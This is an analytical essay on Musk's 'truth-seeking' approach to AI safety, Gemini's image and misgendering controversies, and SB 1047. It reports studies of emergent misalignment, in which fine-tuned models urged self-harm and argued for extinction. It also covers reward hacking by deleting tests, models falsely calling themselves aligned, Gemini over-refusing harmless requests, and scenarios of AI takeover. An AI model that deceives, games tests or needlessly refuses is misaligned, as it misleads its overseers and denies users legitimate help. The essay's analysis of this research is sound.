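Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". The founding team was 12 men, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). xAI's website named one outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In May 2023 the centre had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should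 be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Hendrycks was an unlikely recruit. When reports of Musk's new company appeared, the centre's newsletter, which he edited, warned that it would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. He then emailed Babuschkin, by now a senior figure at xAI, to ask how the company meant to handle safety, and the conversation turned into a job. According to a profile in TIME, he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest. He stood by the warning, too, saying he still regarded competitive pressure as the largest risk factor. When he raised it at their first meeting, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks reasoned that Musk's money would make xAI a leading company anyway, so he might as well help to make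 its systems safer. (He was still an adviser in November 2024, when he also began advising Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for $12 a year, as he told Fortune (2024).)

Hendrycks's appointment complicates the conflation, because anyone who judges AI companies by their ties to effective altruism would have to put xAI on the same list as Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that the Center for AI Safety got more than 90% of its money through Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is one of the effective altruist donors whose funding David Sacks later held against the whole safety movement. Hendrycks denied ever having been an effective altruist. Musk had called a book by one of effective altruism's founders "a close match for my philosophy".

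At a live audio event on Twitter two days after the launch, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic. According to the transcript on Readwise, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He again tied political correctness to disaster. CMSWire reported that he warned against training an AI not to say what it thinks is true, and pointed out that things go wrong in *2001: A Space Odyssey* when HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of the crew, is ordered to lie.

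People who worried about catastrophic risk had mixed reactions to Musk's plan. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten many AI safety researchers read, wrote the friendliest critique, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He expressed "deep affection" for the plan and agreed that programming one culture's morality into AI felt "creepy", but argued that the plan wouldn't work and would be bad if it did, because scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. Michael Cohen, a safety researcher at Oxford, had been harsher in *TIME* that spring, calling it "ludicrous" to think that giving more people AI they couldn't control would fix the dangers of uncontrolled AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on extinction, that Musk's plan had "publicly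 misfired" because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI.

The critics doubted that fixing a chatbot's politics, or making it curious, would do much to reduce the risk of extinction. Their objections were not a defense of woke chatbots, and Alexander conceded much of Musk's complaint about them. Other researchers told *TIME* they feared that the language of the social media wars would spoil cooperation in a field that badly needed it.

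### Spicy questions

Musk repeated his warnings about AI at the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain at the start of November 2023. Within days xAI introduced its chatbot. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) described a bot with "a rebellious streak", modelled on the comic novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, that drew on live posts from X and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The company called it a very early product, the best it could do with two months of training.

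"Spicy" is a bad word for this purpose because it could describe a request for a lethal virus as well as one for a rude joke. A company that feared catastrophe would want to answer more requests for jokes and fewer for viruses, but the slogan doesn't distinguish between them. The slogan may have been just a joke written in a hurry, but it was the public's introduction to the product that Musk had described as the best path to safety.

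In May 2024, Musk also invited engineers to join xAI if they believed in pursuing the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". Fortune (2024) reported the invitation while he was raising money for the company.

### Gemini's Founding Fathers

Until early 2024 Musk's case that woke AI lies depended mostly on refusals and slanted answers. Then Google handed him pictures.

At the start of February, Google added an image generator to Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT. About three weeks later, an X account called End of Wokeness posted the images Gemini produced when asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers. They showed a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Other users got medieval British kings who were not white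 and a dark-skinned German soldier from 1943. Gemini also refused many requests for pictures of white people.

How often this happened is uncertain. In a *Washington Post* story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News (2024), a reporter tested Gemini before Google switched the feature off. The reporter asked for pictures of an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and several other people, and got white people each time.

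The likeliest cause is a hidden rewriting of users' requests:

1. A user types a few words, such as "a Founding Father of America".
2. Because a few words leave most of a picture undecided, a language model expands them into a detailed description.
3. Standing instructions tell that model to vary the race and sex of the people, so it adds a term such as "South Asian".
4. The image generator draws the expanded description, which the user never sees.

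Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) favoured this account. One user claimed to have got Gemini to describe the system, and OpenAI had openly done something similar in 2022. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, suggested a second possibility to the *Post*. Gemini might have generated, say, ten pictures, ranked those of darker-skinned people first, and shown only the top four. Either method can be applied after a model has been trained.

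Companies adopted such tricks because the untouched models were biased. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked OpenAI's image generator 20 times for "a successful person" and got 20 young men in business clothes who all appeared to be white. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the hidden description began with the words "a diverse group", but when they asked for "rich people", it didn't mention diversity. The correction was crude, but leaving it out was also inaccurate, because many successful people are not young white men.

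Google quickly admitted the fault. It stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February, and the next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases "that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He did not say whether Google had rewritten users' requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable" (Michigan Public, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, 2024).

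The night before Google's pause, Musk posted a cartoon showing two paths for AI. One was marked "Maximum truth-seeking" beside xAI's logo, and the other "Woke Racist" beside the logos of OpenAI and Gemini. He wrote that he was glad Google had "overplayed their hand" and exposed its "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming" (Telangana Today's *Elon Musk accuses Google AI of "racist, anti-civilizational programming"* (2024)). He also called Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, "this nut" and blamed him for much of the bias, Fortune (2024) reported.

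Gemini's pictures gave Musk a much better example than the Trump poem. They were false because Google had put a social aim ahead of accuracy. Progressives had reason to object as well, since showing the Nazi army as multiracial hides the history of racism. It is harder to call the pictures lies, because by Google's account nobody wanted a Black Founding Father. Engineers wrote a rule with ordinary requests in mind, and the system applied it to cases they hadn't thought of. Krawczyk described the repair as "part of the alignment process", which is a fair use of the term, since this was a small, harmless instance of what safety researchers fear on a large scale, a machine that follows its instructions in a way their writers didn't intend.

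That weekend Musk found an even more useful example for his campaign. A user had asked Gemini whether it would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known transgender woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini had answered no. Musk called this "extremely alarming", given that Gemini would be at the heart of every Google product. Thalen, in *Elon Musk freaks over Google AI's 'woke' refusal to misgender Caitlyn Jenner*, reported that another user then put the question to Grok, xAI's own chatbot, and got nearly the same answer.

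### From misgendering to extinction

On 23 May 2024, Musk spoke by video link at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, and turned the Jenner exchange into a warning about human extinction. He said that rival companies were training their AI to lie, and he cited Gemini's pictures as proof. He told the audience that Gemini had drawn the Founding Fathers as "a diverse group of women", although the best-known images showed men. He then said that a far more powerful system with the same priorities might conclude that "the best way to avoid misgendering would be to destroy all humans" (Dixit, 2024, *Elon Musk's 'truth-seeking' AI*). He argued that by far the safest course was to make AI seek the truth, even when the truth was unpopular.

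*Life on Mars, 'honest' AI, and a job-free future* (Davies, 2024) gives a milder version from the same session. Musk said that programming AI to lie would "backfire very badly". He said Grok would try to be both rigorous and funny, since "if we are going to die, we might as well die laughing", but admitted that it had a lot of catching up to do.

Musk's audience in Paris was not conservative, but his remarks later reached one that was. In September, weeks before the presidential election, he reposted a clip of them with the words "Major concern". NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center, covered the clip. Like Carlson, Perkins (2024) put bias first, presenting the remarks in *Musk Reiterates Concerns 'Extremely Dangerous' Approach to AI* as a dire warning that Big Tech might put political correctness ahead of truth.

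Musk's misgendering story follows a pattern safety researchers have long used, in which a machine receives a harmless goal, pursues it without limit and kills everyone along the way. Musk changed the goal to one that conservatives already disliked, which made an abstract danger vivid to people who might never have read a paper on alignment. But in the researchers' stories the goal hardly matters. A machine bent on making paperclips is as deadly as one bent on avoiding misgendering, because the danger comes from the relentless pursuit. Musk instead blamed the goal and proposed to give the machine a better one.

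## Would a truth-seeking AI be a safe one?

Musk thinks truth is a better goal for AI. In early 2024, after seeing Gemini's answer about Caitlyn Jenner, he wrote that the best approach to AI safety was to be "maximally truth-seeking" and that this was, in his opinion, "the only approach that would work", according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). He has defended the idea in similar terms since xAI's launch discussion in July 2023. His case contains two separate arguments.

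One argument is about lying:

1. Training an AI to be politically correct makes it say things it doesn't believe, or hold back things it does.
2. This teaches the AI to lie.
3. A powerful AI that has learned to lie may do terrible things.

xAI's own summary of the launch, reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI* (2023), has Musk calling it very dangerous "to grow an AI and teach it to lie". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how the harm might come about. An AI programmed to lie, or to hold "axioms that are incompatible", could "go insane and do terrible things".

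The other argument is about curiosity:

1. An AI whose purpose is to understand the universe will be curious about everything in it.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. So the AI will want humanity to survive and develop.

Musk said at the launch that "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined were probably less interesting.

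Musk connects the two arguments by pointing out that nobody can understand the universe while deluded about it. That is true, but understanding the universe only requires an AI to have accurate beliefs, while the argument about lying requires it to tell people the truth. An AI could understand physics better than any human and still lie about its plans, just as a swindler uses accurate knowledge of his victims to deceive them.

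### Tact, refusal and lying

Lying is asserting something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. A doctor lies if she tells a man she knows is dying that he is fine, but not if she refuses to discuss another patient's illness or breaks bad news gently. By this definition, a chatbot that refuses to answer isn't lying, even if its reason for refusing is silly.

Musk's wider definition of lying is a problem for his argument because it includes refusals, even a chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow a lethal virus. If refusals taught models to deceive, and deceptive models were deadly, then the refusals most useful for preventing a catastrophe would also help cause one.

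Some cases do support Musk. If a chatbot refuses to write a poem about one politician, saying it never writes about politicians, and then writes one about his opponent, its excuse is false. A model that learned to deny a well-supported finding because it was unwelcome would be lying, if anything a model does counts as lying. Selective silence can also mislead, since someone who reads only about one side's virtues gets a false picture even if every sentence is true.

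Ordinary chatbot training probably doesn't consist mainly of cases like these. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI used a 2022 fine-tuning method from Ouyang and colleagues, who wanted their models to be honest as well as helpful and harmless. On a standard test of truthfulness, their fine-tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original model.

Patel raised a different problem. He told Musk that politics is a small part of training, and that most of the computing goes into having models solve problems that a program then checks. A model can sometimes get its reward by cheating, for example by deleting the test its code was supposed to pass, which researchers call reward hacking. A model rewarded for claiming to have solved a problem it hasn't solved is learning to lie much more literally than one that learns to be polite about gender. Anyone who accepts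 Musk's third premise should therefore worry about reward hacking at least as much as about political correctness.

Musk answered that "reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket will blow up no matter what its designer claims. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still fool people about what it had done. Musk then made the better suggestion of building tools that trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its source inside the model. He said Anthropic had done good work on this.

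### From HAL 9000 to insecure code

Musk has defended his third premise largely by citing HAL 9000, the killer computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told Patel that HAL had orders to take the astronauts to an alien monolith and not to let them know about it, so it "concluded that it therefore had to take them there dead". He said the lesson was not to make AI lie.

The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, was baffled by this reading. He takes the story to be about a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Musk's reading is closer to Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which attributes HAL's breakdown to the conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. But HAL also lacked a firm rule that put the astronauts' lives above the secret. With such a rule, it would have been evasive but wouldn't have killed anyone.

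Since 2025, experiments have given the film's premise some support. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, then asked it about matters unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment. Musk's argument depends on something like this, because he has to explain how a chatbot that misleads people about gender could become one that kills them.

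Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far. They took eight models that anyone can download, fine-tuned each on 13 sets of bad examples, and tested the resulting models on about 3,200 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from flattery to help with weapons of mass destruction. They left out items on the subject of each model's training, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was not scored on medical advice. Two other AI models graded the answers. A score of 0 meant the fine-tuned model behaved no worse than before, and 1 meant it behaved as badly as the test could measure.

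Two of the 13 sets come close to what Musk has in mind. One contained answers that told users what they wanted to hear, and the other contained answers with invented facts. Averaged over the eight models, their scores were 0.33 and 0.31, each more than twice the score for training on incorrect financial advice. Training on good answers to the same questions changed almost nothing. Deception rose in all eight models, though barely in one, and worsened more than any other behaviour for nine of the 13 sets. It was already common before this training, appearing in 46% to 70% of answers on these tests.

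So teaching a model to flatter or make things up can damage its behaviour elsewhere, which is a point in Musk's favour. The amount of damage depends heavily on the model. Average scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which may also have lost some general ability. Betley's original method, training on insecure code, hardly worked on these eight models when the researchers tested them with Betley's own eight questions.

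Other follow-ups disagree about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large, whereas Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learned the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided most of the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that results could depend on trivial details such as the length of the training answers. Misalignment had seemed to vanish after a few good examples largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones.

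The leading explanation is that models contain something like a cast of characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to a "misaligned persona", and showed that training a model on bad examples in one narrow area strengthened them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single pattern, and weakening patterns brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched the patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

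At xAI's launch, Musk argued against simply teaching AI right from wrong, saying that programming morality into an AI risked producing its opposite. He called this the "Waluigi problem", after Luigi's evil counterpart in Nintendo's games, Hawley reported in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that there was little evidence for it, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism and it had never started praising Hitler.

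Musk's worry seems more plausible now than it did in 2023, because many models do seem to have a hidden villainous persona, or "Waluigi", that can be brought out. But that persona apparently comes from the books and web pages used in pre-training. The OpenAI researchers also produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training, so a company can't avoid the problem by skipping that training.

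None of these experiments trained a model to be tactful or to refuse rude jokes. Most of the starting models had already been through ordinary safety training, which includes refusals and diplomatic phrasing, and they were well behaved. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave no misaligned answers before the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial advice. Afterwards, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. If politeness training drove models insane, misaligned answers should have appeared before the fine-tuning.

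The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that honesty and good behaviour go together. The bad training also lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. Depending on the method, its honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, and misaligned answers fell by 40% to 50%. But the model still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so making it more honest didn't make it safe.

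### Caitlyn Jenner and the bomb

Musk's favourite example is about a rule against misgendering, and only indirectly about lying. Gemini ruled out misgendering Jenner even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, then called the question complex, said there was "no easy answer", and added that misgendering was a form of discrimination. The Siasat Daily's *Gemini AI at heart of every Google product is extremely alarming* reported that Jenner herself said she would definitely prefer to be misgendered.

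The answer shows the problem with a rule that allows no exceptions. "Don't misgender people" is a reasonable instruction for nearly every conversation a chatbot will have, and its writers probably did not consider nuclear war. But the rule is meant to spare people distress, so it makes no sense to follow it when doing so would kill them all. A system that fails to make this exception has learned the rule without the reason for it, and no one can tell which other rules it has learned the same way.

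Some rigidity is useful, though. A chatbot can't check whether missiles are in the air, and people who want forbidden answers often invent emergencies. If claiming an apocalypse were enough to get instructions for a lethal virus, the rule against giving them would be worthless. A company can allow exceptions to the rule about courtesy because little is lost if the emergency turns out to be fake.

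The example is much weaker as evidence about what real systems would do. Gemini was producing text about a hypothetical case and had no control over real missiles. Its answers also varied. Musk had shared another version of the puzzle, about a racial slur, but by the time Futurism retried it for *Gemini Gaffes*, Gemini agreed that one could use the slur to save the world. The fault wasn't limited to companies that Musk calls woke, either. Daily Dot (2024) reported that Musk's own chatbot, Grok, gave a matching answer, that it is "never acceptable to intentionally misgender someone".

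Musk has kept repeating the story he told in Paris, in which an AI wipes out humanity to prevent misgendering. He told it to the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025, according to Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*. In a variation that October, he told Rogan that an AI devoted to diversity might rule out straight white men altogether and execute him and Rogan. Smart (2025) quotes the remark in full in *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI*.

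Gemini answered that one should not misgender Jenner. An AI that follows this rule, however stubbornly, has no reason to hurt anyone. It would let a war happen rather than misgender someone, which is bad enough, but it would not start a war. The extinction story requires an AI whose goal is to eliminate misgendering from the world by any available means. Companies give chatbots rules like the one in Gemini's answer. Safety researchers do worry that training could accidentally produce goals to be pursued by any means, but Gemini's answer was not an example of one.

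Musk's remedy doesn't fit the case well either. Gemini misjudged how much the deaths in a nuclear war matter compared with an insult, not how many there would be. An AI could know every fact in physics and still make that mistake. Gemini needed better moral judgement, which Musk was reluctant to program. "If you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality," he had said in 2023. That is a fair question about abortion or gender, but a strange one about killing everybody, which almost every moral tradition condemns.

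### Fruit flies and chimpanzees

The argument from curiosity is supposed to avoid the problem by making the AI value humanity without any moral instruction. Alexander objected that interest is not the same as kindness, since scientists study fruit flies without being kind to them. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

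Alexander suggested that an AI that found both happiness and misery interesting might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, run simulations based on what it learned, and have no further use for real humans. Or it might watch humans for a thousand years and then prefer to try intelligent lizards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because people living good lives are an inefficient way to produce truths.

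Musk gave his best answer to this kind of objection when Patel asked why an AI wouldn't find its own robots more interesting than people. He said that eliminating humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humans develop. This is a better argument than the line about rocks. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation spread across the solar system could leave that light to humans and lose almost no energy, and nobody could rerun human history once it had stopped.

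The argument makes it plausible that a curious AI would keep some humans, or at least very good records of them, but it doesn't show that those humans would be free or happy. Zvi adds that Musk keeps comparing humanity with dull alternatives such as rocks or identical robots. A superintelligence looking for the most interesting use of a planet would have many more options, including varied robots or humans altered to be more entertaining.

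Musk's own comparison also suggests that the argument from curiosity leaves out whether an AI would care what happens to humans. When Patel remarked that humans, in trying to understand the universe, had not expanded the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that humans had set up protected zones for them. That is true, but humans have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories, and in 1961 NASA sent one named Ham into space. The people who sent Ham were very curious about him, while others campaigned for reserves because they cared what happened to the animals.

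The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general principle in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine might want to cure disease, count grains of sand or fill the galaxy with paperclips, and becoming cleverer would make it better at getting what it wanted without making it want something nicer. (Some philosophers disagree, because they believe that there are moral truths and that a sufficiently rational mind would be moved by them.)

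Musk proposes to choose the AI's goal rather than rely on intelligence to supply a good one, so the thesis doesn't refute him directly. But it undercuts his hope that seeking truth can substitute for having good values. Two machines could agree on every fact about human beings while one aimed to protect them and the other aimed to use their atoms, and accurate beliefs would help both. Patel made this point by reminding Musk that Soviet and Nazi scientists had discovered real physics. Musk answered that people stuck in such a system would do their physics within it, and he cited Wernher von Braun, who he said had only wanted to go to the moon. But von Braun had to be rigorous about the truth to build rockets that killed thousands of people in London and Antwerp.

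Even if curiosity were a perfect goal, xAI would still have to train an AI to have it. Alexander imagined the company rewarding an AI whenever it acted curious and punishing it whenever it didn't. The AI might dig up lost Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons because it had the kind of curiosity xAI intended. Or it might do these things because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it would do best to empty the solar system so that there were no positions left to get wrong. Both AIs would behave the same way during training. Alexander granted that every company has this problem, but he thought the results of a failed attempt at curiosity would be unusually bad. He preferred an AI that followed orders, because its owner could tell it to stop.

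Musk doesn't think orders will work for long, because he doesn't expect people to stay in charge of a machine far cleverer than they are. This reply is the strongest argument for his plan. If he is right, obedience is at best a temporary safeguard, and safety eventually depends on the AI's own goals. He admitted to Patel that he can't guarantee success: "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties."

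But this is a reason to give an AI good values, not to favour curiosity over concern for people. Musk seems to see that curiosity alone isn't enough. He told Patel that he would certainly impress on Grok, "that's your daddy", and remind it to expand human consciousness. However jokingly he put it, that is a moral instruction. If he is willing to add it, he is no longer relying on curiosity alone to make the AI safe, and he can no longer object to programming morality.

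### Honesty as a safeguard

The argument about lying holds up better than the one about curiosity, though the part that holds up has little to do with political correctness. Honesty is a common aim among people who try to align AI, including many who think Musk's plan would get everyone killed. As AI systems do more work than people can check, their owners must increasingly rely on what the systems report about their own actions. A model that reports when it has skipped a test or is unsure lets people find its other faults. If a model has learned to hide its faults, its owner may never learn that it needs to be stopped.

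The same reasoning supports part of Musk's complaint about offensive opinions. If a model has absorbed an ugly or mistaken view, its developers should want to know. Training the model only to hide the view would leave it in place and make it harder to find. But this reasoning supports candour during testing, and a company could follow it and still keep its public chatbot polite.

Even then, honest reports would not be enough. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned an open model on six kinds of harmful material. Some of the resulting models behaved badly and described themselves that way, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. Whether or not these latter models were lying, their descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior, and only outside tests or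 the kind of internal "debugger" Musk described to Patel would have revealed the mismatch.

Someone who fears AI catastrophe therefore has a good reason to object when a company trains a chatbot to state falsehoods for a political purpose, and to that extent Musk's two positions support each other. This reason doesn't apply to refusals, good manners or uneven treatment of jokes, which may be unfair but don't teach a model to deceive. The argument also holds whatever the politics, so it implies that a chatbot that learned to present its owner's opinions as facts would be as dangerous as one that learned to flatter progressives.

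## Why did Musk back SB 1047, and has he backed regulation since?

Musk's main remedy for the danger, apart from building his own AI, has been regulation. For years he called for it only in general terms, but in August 2024 he backed a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which prominent investors on the right were trying to defeat.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, aimed SB 1047 at very large models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could change the calculation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. Most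 start-ups and university departments would have been far below these thresholds.

The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions in which it would use the shutdown. The public would see a redacted copy, and the state attorney general could ask for the full one.
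2. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
3. From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own without a user's request.

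Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from warning the attorney general about an unreasonable risk, or punish them for doing so. Companies also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The bill counted contractors and unpaid safety advisers as employees, so it would presumably have protected xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalties would be at most $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages or order the company to change its conduct.

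SB 1047 defined "critical harm" narrowly, starting with mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also included other "grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

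SB 1047 did not regulate chatbots' opinions, and nothing in it would have made AI more woke. A company could have trained its model to praise Trump, insult him or refuse to discuss him, and the bill would have applied equally. Dangerous information also fell outside the bill if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from another source. A conservative might have objected to the word "equitable" in the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, but the plan needed separate funding and imposed nothing on chatbots. Marc Andreessen's worry that frameworks of control tend to grow is harder to dismiss, since a later legislature could have widened the definition.

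### "A tough call"

On 26 August 2024, Musk wrote on X that it was "a tough call" and would "make some people upset", but that, all things considered, California should probably pass SB 1047. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as society regulates any technology that is "a potential risk to the public", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*. SB 1047 was about mass casualties, while the 65 bills touching on AI that state lawmakers tried to introduce that session also included measures to make companies prove that their algorithms' decisions were unbiased, Carrier Management (2024) reported.

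The Assembly passed SB 1047 two days later by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9. The margins were too wide for Musk's post to have decided either vote. Governor Gavin Newsom still needed persuading.

The endorsement gave Musk some unlikely allies. Fortune (2024) listed Andreessen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the bill's opponents, and Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic pressed for amendments and then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and some opponents dismissed it as an effective-altruist bill. Conservatives often attacked Wiener for his bills on transgender children. Six weeks before endorsing SB 1047, Musk had announced that he would move SpaceX and X out of California over a state law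 about transgender pupils.

Technology investors had more reason than conservative newspapers to be upset by Musk's endorsement. Andreessen's firm had invested in xAI that spring and was fighting the bill. The news report *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) treated the endorsement as a surprise in its headline. The Washington Times (2024), a conservative paper, covered it as an ordinary dispute about regulation. In its account, supporters wanted powerful models to be safe, and opponents feared that the law would stifle innovation, which is a respectable objection unrelated to censorship.

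Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, even though smaller models used in risky ways might be just as dangerous. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener replied that companies building an extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two other bills that Musk's companies later challenged in court. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes, and AB 2013 required AI developers to describe their training data.

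### Conviction or calculation?

The simplest explanation is that Musk believed what he wrote. Testing backed by a public official is close to what he had described to Tucker Carlson 16 months earlier. He seems to have exaggerated only the length of his record. "Over 20 years" would date it to 2004, but his public warnings began in 2014.

A more cynical explanation is that he wanted to hurt OpenAI. He had filed a new lawsuit against the company at the start of August, and it had come out against SB 1047 less than a week before his post. But the bill was poorly suited to that purpose. The pause letter of 2023 would have held OpenAI back while Musk's new company, xAI, caught up, whereas SB 1047 wouldn't have stopped any company from training models. It would have required the same tests and audits of every large developer, and OpenAI had a bigger staff and more experience of safety testing than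 xAI.

Or perhaps Musk gave up little by endorsing the bill. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they couldn't control. SB 1047 would have turned much of that promise into law, and Musk was also planning to leave California.

However, *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* pointed out that leaving wouldn't have exempted xAI. The company was also about to cross the bill's thresholds. In July 2024, Musk announced that xAI had started training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The whole cluster would then perform about 4 × 10^19 calculations a second and reach 10^26 in 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, a low price at the time, that would cost about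 $139 million. The bill would therefore have covered xAI's next big model after about a month of training.

The Seoul promise had no auditor to check it or attorney general to enforce it. Under SB 1047, an outsider would have inspected xAI's unredacted files every year, an xAI executive would have had to sign a statement of the harms Grok might cause, and the company's engineers could have reported it to the state. Musk may well have had mixed motives, and his describing the decision as a tough call suggests that he saw the drawbacks. But xAI stood to lose at least as much from the bill as OpenAI did, so conviction is the best explanation of the three.

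### One chapter out of three

At the end of July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which was meant to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also had chapters on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the whole code, and Meta refused it. xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were very harmful to innovation and the copyright part was overreach.

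The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, and it asks developers to assess and limit risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. xAI accepted these rules about catastrophe and rejected the other chapters, which is the clearest example of Musk's distinction. But the rejected chapters concerned paperwork and other people's copyright, so xAI's complaint was more about cost and access to data than about wokeness. The safety chapter xAI signed also lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks to be assessed, meaning the use of AI to distort what large numbers of people believe or do. That comes closer to regulating a chatbot's words than anything in SB 1047.

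Musk has been far less willing to accept European rules on speech. When the EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its law on online platforms, he called for the EU to be abolished.

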